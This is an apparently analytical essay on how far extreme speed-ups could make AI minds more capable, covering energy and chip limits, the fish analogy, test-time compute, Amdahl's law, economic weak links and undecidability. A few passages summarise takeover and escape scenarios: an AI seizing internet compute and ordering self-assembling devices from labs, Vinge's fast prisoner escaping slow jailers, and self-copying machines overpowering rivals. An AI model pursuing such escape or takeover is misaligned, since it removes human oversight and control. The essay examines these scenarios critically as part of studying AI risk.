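The trillion might instead refer to throughput, the total thinking done by all copies. A trillion copies at human speed need the same 10^27 operations a second as the single fast mind, but they can be far apart, so signal delay doesn't force them into a tiny volume. The Landauer minimum is still three megawatts, no more than a large wind turbine produces.

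Real hardware is far above that minimum. If each copy used 20 watts, like a human brain, a trillion copies would need 20 terawatts. That is roughly the world's total energy use from all fuels, and its electricity generation averages about 3.5 terawatts. If each copy ran on one 700-watt H100 chip, the trillion would need 700 terawatts, or 35 times the world's energy use.

The world also has too few chips. Epoch AI estimated that the stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s. Suppose it has since grown to 50 million. Those chips could perform 5 × 10^22 operations a second, enough to run 50 million brains at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 each, with the right software. A trillion brains would need 20,000 times as much computing power. They would need 200 times as much at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10^13) and 2 million times as much at the high end (10^17).

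Counting operations may make the task look easier than it is. In a discussion of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, one commenter argued that a model with 10^14 synapses would need to read about 10^14 bytes from memory every second, a hundred times what a fast consumer graphics chip can read. An H100 reads about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so each brain would need about 30 of them, and the shortfall would grow to about 600,000-fold. This is one person's rough estimate, but it fits Carlsmith's warning that operations are often not the bottleneck.

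Growth in effective compute could close much of the gap. Genewein and colleagues think this growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, for a total increase of about a thousandfold. That would cut the central shortfall from 20,000-fold to 20-fold. Some of the growth would come from better algorithms, which also reduce the electricity needed for each unit of thinking. The rest would come from more and better chips, and unless those chips become much more efficient, the energy supply will keep the number of copies far below a trillion.

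## Would speed alone put humans in the position of fish?

Physics appears to allow minds hundreds of thousands of times faster than a human one, and perhaps millions. Speed alone might not put us in the position of fish relative to a mind that fast, because fish differ from humans in more than speed. People often compare us to fish when they imagine life alongside such a mind.

### Who compares humans with fish

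Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has compared people to fish in two senses. In October 2023 he asked the audience at a company conference, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" According to Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, he meant people who avoid AI and fall behind those who adopt it. By December 2025 he was comparing all humans to fish. Lee and Hotham (2025), in *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, report that he told South Korea's president that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by a factor of 10,000, and that future AI will be 10,000 times smarter than humans.

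"A goldfish could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon," the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in a 2008 interview, which *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after his death. Vinge expected a world shaped by minds smarter than ours to be just as opaque to us. According to an unconfirmed story, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann told a room of graduate students that they were to the rest of the world as the rest of the world is to fish. If he said it, he was comparing people whose brains all run at about the same speed.

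The analogy combines three separate claims: that we couldn't follow such a mind's thoughts any more than a fish can follow a conversation, that it could do what it liked with us, and that it would care about us as little as most people care about fish.

A faster mind could gain power over slower ones even if they were able to understand its plans. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over what the prisoner experiences as years, he would probably find a way out, although the jailers could understand every step of the plan if someone explained it.

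A gap, however large, doesn't imply indifference either. People keep goldfish as pets, eat tuna and study zebrafish in laboratories, but differences in intelligence don't explain why we treat these fish differently. Son predicts that AI will treat us as we treat pets and try to make us happy. He adds that it won't need to eat us, because it doesn't eat protein.

The remaining question is whether humans could understand the change. Vinge recalled that Hans Moravec objected to his view in 1982, saying he intended to "ride that curve" and would find the change quite clear. Vinge accepted that the problem might never arise for people who became smarter along the way, but Moravec's answer does not help people who stay as they are.

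### Humans as plants

The scientist James Lovelock instead compared humans with plants, on the basis of speed. In Powell's interview, *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, he says that we think 10,000 times faster than plants and that future AI beings, which he calls cyborgs, would be to us what we are to plants. In a passage in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100*, he allows for a millionfold speed advantage in theory but expects about 10,000-fold in practice. He suggests that watching a garden grow gives some idea of how AI systems will feel when they observe human life.

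If a person took ten seconds to answer a question, a mind with k = 10,000 would wait nearly 28 subjective hours for the answer. But it could record the answer and play it back at a comfortable speed, and would then hear an ordinary person talking.

We can do the same with plants. A time-lapse film sped up 10,000 times shows a day's growth in less than nine seconds. Shoots circle and leaves turn towards the light, but nothing in the film looks like a conversation or a plan. Even when plants are sped up to our pace, they differ from people nearly as much as before.

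If we could follow a machine's thoughts when they were played back at our own pace, the machine would only be faster than us. If we still couldn't follow them, we would be in something like the position of a fish, which can't follow a human conversation at any speed. Lovelock seems to expect the second result. When Powell asks him whether humans could communicate with cyborgs, he compares us to a dog trying to understand a genius.

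The machines would also treat us more gently in his comparison than in the fish analogy. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* quotes a passage in which cyborgs may "exhibit collections of live humans", much as people visit Kew Gardens to look at plants.

### A fish brain at 8,600 times normal speed

Lee and Hotham don't report what Son's factor of 10,000 measures, but it is close to the ratio of human to zebrafish neuron counts. The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, although *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. An adult zebrafish has about ten million (Friedrich, Genoud and Wanner, 2013, *Analyzing the structure and function of neuronal circuits in zebrafish*). That makes the ratio about 8,600, or between 6,100 and 9,900 on Goriely's range. A goldfish is larger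 than a zebrafish and probably has more neurons, which would lower the ratio.

We can use these counts to compare speed with size. Suppose that every neuron updates its state 100 times a second. A brain with N neurons and a speed-up factor k then performs

N × 100 × k

updates a second. For a human at normal speed this is 8.6 × 10^12. The table shows how fast other brains would have to run to reach the same total.

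| Brain | Neurons | k needed to match a human |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | 100 thousand | 860,000 |
| Adult zebrafish | 10 million | 8,600 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 0.33 |

The elephant's place in the table is a reason not to rank minds by neuron count alone, since where the neurons are and how they connect also matter. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that the elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as ours, but that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of specialised needs in sensation and movement. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

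At k = 8,600, the sped-up zebrafish could do whatever zebrafish can do in a tiny fraction of the usual time. That includes more than people often assume. Friedrich and colleagues list territorial behaviour, recognition of kin, learning by association and finding the way around a space. *Quantity as a Fish Views It* describes neurons that respond differently to two dots and to five, even in larvae. But we have no reason to think that the faster fish would use grammar or prove theorems.

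Speed alone could put humans in the position of fish in terms of raw activity. A single processor can simulate a large network by working through the parts one after another, and a fish brain at this speed performs enough updates to do the same for every neuron in a human brain. But it would also need somewhere to store the current state of 86 billion neurons and the strengths of about 10^14 connections, as well as instructions for the simulation and a way to follow them. Running a fish brain faster supplies none of these, so the extra updates would only speed up what the fish brain already does.

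### A thousand years as a dog

Vinge makes the same point with a dog in his 1993 essay. He calls a mind equivalent to a human's but faster "weakly superhuman", and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than a higher clock speed. He then imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Those thousand years would take under nine hours at a million times normal speed and about a thirtieth of a second at a trillion times.

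Vinge leaves the question open but plainly expects the answer to be no. Dogs have lived alongside people for many thousands of years without learning to read. This is only weak support for his view, because each dog starts almost from nothing and dies within two decades, while a single dog that lived for a thousand years could build on what it had learned.

He also doubts that speed would keep benefiting a human mind indefinitely. After a few thousand years, he writes, a mind that never grows would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. This is an untested guess. If he is right, a human mind running a trillion times faster would reach that state in about a tenth of a second.

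*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) develops the distinction between speed and intelligence more carefully. Hutter, a computer scientist, imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, run on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings sped up together, the inhabitants wouldn't notice any difference. If they could see our world, it would appear to slow down, and its people would seem slower "but not dumber".

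From our side, the software minds would seem to race ahead. For a while we could record them and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. At k = 10,000, one day of recordings would take 27 years to watch when slowed to our pace. Eventually our equipment would be too slow to record them at all. Hutter adds that efficiently compressed information looks exactly like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, so a very advanced society might look like noise from outside. The insiders would experience nothing unusual and the outsiders would see only noise, so he asks whether an intelligence explosion would have happened at all.

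The result changes if the minds speed up but their surroundings don't. Each mind then has more time to think about each observation, so Hutter expects it to make better decisions. There may be a limit, though, to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information. Adding more minds at the same speed would let the society invent things sooner, but no individual would become more intelligent.

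Hutter thinks speed and intelligence are different, because humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms. He is also reluctant to call one program more intelligent than another if it always gives the same answers, only faster. But many AI programs give better answers when they have more time, so extra speed makes them more capable. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

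### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. Similarly, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If explanation works the same way, there is no further jump to make like the one from fish to human. Another mind could exceed ours only in speed and memory, and people already extend both with writing and computers.

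Deutsch's view implies that we would always pass the playback test. Someone with enough patience and paper could eventually understand any thought of a superintelligence. The fish analogy would then be wrong about understanding, however fast the machine was.

The comparison with computers doesn't prove that the human mind can understand everything. Very simple devices can be general-purpose computers, but they can't explain anything without a suitable program. The dispute is over whether the human mind has a program for understanding everything. The rule that all general-purpose computers can perform the same computations also assumes unlimited time and memory, as The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* points out, and no real mind has either.

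Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence rests on abilities that extra time doesn't seem to provide. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Bostrom's example of animals that don't reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. This is better evidence than Vinge's dog, because people show the animals what to do instead of leaving them to discover it, and the animals still can't learn it. Bostrom also points to people who lack a particular mental ability, such as some social skills, and don't match others at tasks that depend on it despite having the same opportunities to learn.

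Deutsch can accept the evidence about animals, since he doesn't think animals are universal explainers. The human cases are harder to reconcile with his view, although he could say these people can still reach the same understanding by a slower method. People do sometimes learn explicit rules for situations that others handle by instinct.

*Superintelligence 5* mentions vision as an example of powerful dedicated machinery. Digital minds might have similar machinery in fields where humans must rely on slow, general reasoning. If recognising a face takes the brain 10^14 operations (a tenth of a second at Carlsmith's central estimate), someone using general reasoning to do the same calculation by hand, at one operation a second without rest, would need about three million years. With k = 10^12, it would take 100 seconds.

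If Deutsch is right, speed matters more than Vinge's dog example suggests. Given enough memory, a very fast human mind could work through problems that are out of reach for ordinary humans, including ones that normally require a special ability. But a person can complete a calculation without understanding it. Someone who recognised a face by arithmetic would get the right name but might have no sense of having seen anyone. Similarly, a person could follow every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and have no idea why it worked. Deutsch would say that a human could still find the explanation.

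An experiment probably couldn't settle this. If people failed to understand an idea after a thousand years, Deutsch could say that they needed longer. His claim also makes little practical difference, because someone who needs three million years to understand a fast machine can respond to it no better than someone who never will. Bostrom says only that the other forms of superintelligence could not grasp some problems directly "in practice", so he and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to.

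### Is there a ladder to climb?

Both sides assume that minds can be ranked. The writer Kevin Kelly rejects this in an essay in The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Evolution isn't a ladder either, he says, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

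Kelly expects AI systems to exceed humans in many dimensions, and his long list of possible minds begins with one like ours but faster at answering. But he thinks designers always have to make trade-offs, so no single system will do everything better than we do.

His objection works well against Son's number, because calling a mind 10,000 times smarter than ours requires a scale of intelligence with a zero and a unit, and a count of neurons isn't one. It works less well against the fish analogy, because one mind can be better than another at every task that matters to the other, even if no single number describes either of them. Fish may be better than us at some kinds of perception, but they still don't understand the nets we catch them with.

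Hutter goes further and offers a single number. He and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In simplified form, their measure is

Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V,

where V is how well the agent can expect to do in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2^(−K) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An agent that does well in many kinds of environment gets a high score, and one that only plays chess gets a low score.

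This answers Kelly's complaint that no single scale exists, but only in theory. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the score of a person or a squirrel. The choice of weights is also open to dispute. Kelly could reply that any list of abilities becomes a single number once somebody decides how much each one counts.

In the model that Sotala describes, an agent and its environment take turns, with one action and one observation in each step. The agent's score on the measure depends on which actions it chooses, not on how long it takes to choose them. Running the same agent a trillion times faster therefore leaves its score unchanged, unless it uses the extra time to choose better actions.

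The scale also has a maximum of 1, so humans would have to score below 0.0001 for anything to be 10,000 times as intelligent as they are. Hutter doubts that we are close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out. He illustrates the idea of a maximum with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player who never lost would already be as intelligent as possible, and faster thinking would add nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computation, so there is still room to improve.

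### Trading thinking time for ability

Researchers can't make a dog or a fish think faster, but they can let a weaker AI system think for longer and see whether it matches a stronger one.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how well more search before each move could make up for less training in programs that play the board game Hex. A program trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well. If this exchange rate held indefinitely, a trillionfold increase in thinking could make up for roughly ten billion times less training.

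There is no evidence that this trade holds anywhere near that far. Hex also suits it unusually well, because the rules are fixed and a program can work out the exact result of any sequence of moves without testing anything in the outside world. Like chess, Hex has a perfect strategy, which no amount of extra thinking can improve.

Even a very large speed-up might make software only modestly more effective. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, considers what would happen if the maximum effectiveness of software grew only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in speed would then add the same fixed amount, so a trillionfold speed-up would add 12 such steps. He offers this as one way the intelligence explosion might fail to happen, not as an established law.

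With language models, the simplest way to use extra thinking is to try again. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 250 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested repeated attempts on real software bugs. One model fixed 15.9% of them with a single attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The method depends on a way to recognise a correct answer, which for these bugs meant running a set of tests.

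In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu and colleagues (2025) let small models produce many solutions to mathematics problems and used another model to score the solutions. A model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on two sets of competition problems. A model with 1 billion parameters beat the large one on the easier set, with up to 512 attempts per problem, but lost on the harder set. The model that scored the solutions could be larger than the small models that produced them.

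The formula suggests why extra attempts help more on easier problems. A mind that is k times faster can make k attempts in the time of one, so at k = 10^12 even a one-in-a-trillion chance becomes a 63% chance. But a trillion attempts don't help if p is zero, and barely help if p is far below one in a trillion. A dog hitting keys at random on a 30-key typewriter has about a one in 10^1,477 chance of typing a particular 1,000-character proof, and a trillion attempts raise that only to about one in 10^1,465. Whether speed can replace ability therefore depends on whether the slower mind already has some realistic chance of success.

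A model can also use the extra time for one longer chain of thought instead of more attempts, which can help but sometimes makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and certain models paid more attention to those details the longer they reasoned.

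All these experiments compare systems with much the same kinds of ability. A small language model and a large one both learn from human text, and both can write a proof, even if the small one usually gets it wrong. So the results suggest that speed could make up for a fair amount of ordinary human weakness, such as carelessness or lack of practice. They are much weaker evidence about a gap like the one between a fish and a person, where the slower mind may have no useful first attempt to improve on.

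## What would stay slow for a very fast mind?

Most projects involve more than thinking. A mind that solved every intellectual problem instantly would still have to wait for cells to grow, factories to be built and regulators to reply. A trillionfold gain in thinking speed might therefore make a whole project only a few times faster.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same formula works for a project. Let p be the share of the project's time that goes on thinking. If the thinking becomes k times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

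S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

times faster. As k grows, p / k shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p).

Suppose physical work takes up 10% of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. Thinking 100 times faster then makes the project 9.2 times faster. A further ten-billionfold increase in thinking speed, to a trillion times faster, raises that by only 9%, to 10 times faster.

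| Physical share of the time | Speed-up at k = 10 | At k = 100 | At k = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |

To become even half a trillion times faster, a ten-year project could include no more than a third of a millisecond of physical work. Pure mathematics probably comes closest to meeting that limit, because a mind can check a proof without interacting with the outside world.

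### Developing one drug

Drug development is near the other extreme. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who co-founded and runs the AI company Anthropic, gives rough times for each kind of experiment in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years.

The table uses an invented ten-year project that fits these ranges. Its cell experiments take ten rounds of about five weeks each, and each round builds on the last.

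| Stage | At human speed | With k = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, design, analysis and writing | 3 years | a tenth of a millisecond |
| Cell experiments | 1 year | 1 year |
| Animal studies | 1 year | 1 year |
| Trials in people | 5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 10 years | 7 years |

Here p is 0.3, so the ceiling is 1.4. A mind with k = 100 would need seven years and 11 days, and making it another ten billion times faster would save only about 11 days. A mind a trillion times faster than a human's would wait about 96 billion subjective years for each round of cell experiments, or seven times the age of the universe.

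### Experiments

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he responds to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. Within a few more hours, it works out how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Within two days, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

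Kelly argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the literature, because scientists haven't yet collected the data needed to answer the question. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that a computer could simulate a cell much faster than a real cell lives. But researchers would still have to test the simulation against real cells, and those tests could go only as fast as the cells do.

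One step in the scenario, predicting how proteins fold, has since turned out to depend largely on computation. The AI system AlphaFold does this far better than decades of physics modelling did. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so its success also supports Kelly's point about data.

A fast mind would face similar delays when it learned a skill. Sotala describes research on human experts that found people improve with practice only if they get good feedback. Weather forecasters become skilled because they soon find out whether they were right, while experience helps parole officers and clinical psychologists less because their feedback is much poorer. A mind with k = 10^12 would wait 2.7 billion subjective years to check a forecast for the next day, although it could practise on old weather records in the meantime. It could learn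 chess without this delay by playing against itself.

Kelly concludes that we can relax, because not much will happen on the day after a superhuman AI appears. He may be right about that day, but his argument doesn't show how much faster progress could eventually become. In a field where experiments take up only 1% of the time, progress could become 100 times faster even if the experiments took as long as they do now.

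### Building things

The 2018 forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* extends the argument to construction. A superintelligence that wanted to overpower its rivals would need data centres, energy, raw materials and factories. Better technology would speed up construction, but only after the technology itself had been built. An advanced factory needs precise parts, which require machine tools that have to come from an older factory.

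A commenter called Denkenberger replied that a machine able to copy itself would avoid most of this. If each copy took 100 seconds, one machine could become about 5 × 10^21 in two hours, after 72 doublings. Denkenberger called two hours optimistic but thought days were reasonable.

The doubling time may matter less than the supply of materials. *E. coli* bacteria can double about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so they could complete 72 doublings in a day if they had enough food. Denkenberger suggested that the machines could collect enough uranium from the sea for a million nuclear missiles. Based on another commenter's inputs, they would have to process about half the water in the Mediterranean, although the commenter calculated that it would take more than the whole sea. Moving half the Mediterranean in a few days would be an enormous physical task, however clever the machines were.

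### Human decisions and law

Amodei also lists constraints that come from humans, such as legal requirements for clinical trials, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back several technologies that work well, including nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts. For a mind with k = 10,000, a one-month public consultation would last more than 800 subjective years.

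Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei was confident that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre is achievable soon, but less certain when the economic returns would follow. He gave this uncertainty as a reason for Anthropic to spend cautiously, since even a small error in timing could ruin the company.

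Adoption can be slow even when no law or committee delays it. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to install, but that it is hard to get people to start using it.

People can choose to remove human delays, unlike the delays of cell biology. If a government let machines approve drugs, machine thinking would replace months of human deliberation and k would then apply to that step, but the government would give up its chance to say no.

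### Returns to intelligence

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and over what period, just as economists ask about extra labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and extra intelligence may likewise add little in a laboratory that has run out of data. Amodei rejects as extreme both the view that superhuman AI would transform the world within seconds or days and the view that it would add very little.

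In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

The guess depends on his view that more than half of progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Some also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

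The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can delay biology by decades. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup, because hindsight makes a successful idea look more obvious than it was, and nobody has counted the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain from faster thinking alone would require physical work to take up no more than a tenth of the time, which is unlikely in a field where single experiments last for months. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on AI changing the experiments too, which he expects. He describes a "virtual biologist" that invents new methods and directs laboratory work rather than only analysing other people's data.

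### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model output as the result of many tasks, all of them essential. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some of these tasks, which account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

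(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output is limited by the tasks that machines haven't taken over, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling, with s in place of p. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which gives lower ceilings.

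| Tasks with infinite productivity | Output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work (a third of costs) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row is their estimate for automating all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. A gain of 19% (they give 18%) is remarkably small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. But the calculation leaves the people who did that work idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%.

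The results depend strongly on σ, as the bottom row shows. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, the substitution between capital and labour. All such estimates come from an economy in which machines have never done most of the thinking.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines gradually take over more tasks and help to produce new ideas. If automation continues in its historical pattern, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite in the model shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures are preliminary. They used ChatGPT's answers to work out which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

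Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario is too slow. In the version it discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% because machines will take over tasks sooner. This could happen because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, any cognitive tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them.

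Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The comparison applies less well to a machine that thinks, because it could make that decision too, leaving only the slow steps that don't consist of thought.

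An earlier version of the essay, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. For example, someone who used AI to break into the financial system would need to succeed at only one thing.

### Evidence from programming

Programming provides a small-scale test, because AI has sped up writing code far more than the rest of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If we treat these figures as k = 2.8 and S = 1.3, Amdahl's law gives p = 0.36, which would mean that writing code made up just over a third of the work behind a release. Releases could then be at most 1.6 times as fast, however quickly AI wrote the code.

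This is only a loose fit, because the 180% is the top of a range, more activity isn't the same as faster work, and a team may put extra code into bigger releases instead of more frequent ones. The share of slow work can also change. When machines do most of the checking as well as the writing, as in the Bun port, much less of the project waits for people.

### How far could a fast mind raise the ceiling?

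The ceilings above assume that the slow steps stay as slow as they are now. If a fast mind could make them m times shorter, the formula would become

S = 1 / ((1 − p) / m + p / k),

with a ceiling of m / (1 − p). The next table applies several possible improvements to the ten-year drug project.

| Change | Physical time left | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Half as much time on cell and animal experiments | 6 years | 1.7 |
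| Simulation replaces all cell and animal experiments | 5 years | 2 |
| Trials in people take nine months | 2 years 9 months | 3.6 |
| Simulation and nine-month trials together | 9 months | 13 |

A mind with billions of subjective years to think between results could choose each experiment very carefully, and so need fewer of them. How many it could skip depends on how much it can infer from each result, which is also limited. In this project, even a perfect choice of experiments before the trials would raise the ceiling on the speedup only to 2, because the trials alone take five years.

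The same limit applies to simulation unless it can also replace trials in people. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea that it could replace most experiments absurd, because most of the simulations needed would take far too much computation. Kelly objects that people must first test a simulation against reality. This matters less over many projects, because once researchers trust a simulated liver, they can use it for every later drug.

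The largest single gain comes from finding a better drug. Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a huge study. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved the mRNA ones in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He considers about a year realistic for a drug's whole development, which would raise the ceiling in our example to 10. Drugs against ageing are harder to test quickly, because their effects take decades to appear. Researchers would need an early biological sign that reliably predicts the result.

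Running many experiments at once can shorten a single project if researchers were testing candidates one after another and could have tested them together. Otherwise the drug still takes seven years, but a laboratory network that develops 100 drugs in parallel finishes all 100 in that time. The formula covers only how long one project takes. The number of projects that can run at once depends on how many laboratories, animals and volunteers are available.

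This explains an apparent inconsistency in Amodei's forecasts. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both would mean progress at 100 times the normal rate or more. Experiments have a fixed delay and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times, which leaves little room for progress in a single year. A decade allows several rounds, each with a vast number of experiments.

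Faster tools could shorten the delay. A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei largely agrees about the long run, when he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them. If new instruments made every physical step in the drug project ten times faster, the ceiling on the project's speedup would rise from 1.4 to 14. But somebody has to build and test the instruments first, at the old speed, and better equipment doesn't make a patient respond to treatment sooner. For the whole project to run a trillion times faster, five years of trials in people would have to take about 0.16 milliseconds.

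## Which questions can more computing power not answer?

A very fast mind couldn't answer every question, even if it never had to wait for laboratories or regulators. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence. Three restrict what it can do (physics, the pace of real events and the difficulty of rearranging matter), and three restrict what it can find out (ignorance, the amount of computation required and logic). They add that we can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. But we can work out how much a trillion times more computing power would help with each limit on knowledge.

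### Undecidable questions

Logic sets the strictest limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a program, H, could always correctly predict whether any program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If we give D its own text and H predicts that D stops, D runs forever. If H predicts that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

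Speed plays no part in this argument, so a trillion times more computing power wouldn't give us a general method for telling whether a program will stop. It would only let us run each program for a trillion times as many steps and identify the ones that stop in that time. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will never stop. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. With a trillion times as much checking they could reach about 4 × 10^30, but unless they found a counterexample, the conjecture would still be open. A proof could still settle it, because Turing's result only rules out a method that works for every program.

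Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. If a computer can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers have no proof from them. A faster search can't find a proof that doesn't exist. Mathematicians can add new axioms, but the larger set will also have unprovable truths.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, argues that no general procedure can tell whether a long calculation has a shortcut. A superintelligence would therefore often look for a shortcut, fail to find one, and not know whether it had missed one.

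These limits don't give humans an advantage over machines. The usual view is that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, so human reasoning has the same limits. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

### Searching through every possibility

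Many questions have an answer that a computer could certainly find, given enough time. For these questions, the benefit of more computing power depends on how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The table shows the largest problem that a machine could handle with a trillion times more computing power, starting from an arbitrary size.

| Problem | Steps needed for size n | Starting size | With 10^12 times more computing |
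|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two n × n tables of numbers | n^3 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Try every n-bit key | 2^n | 60 bits | about 100 bits |
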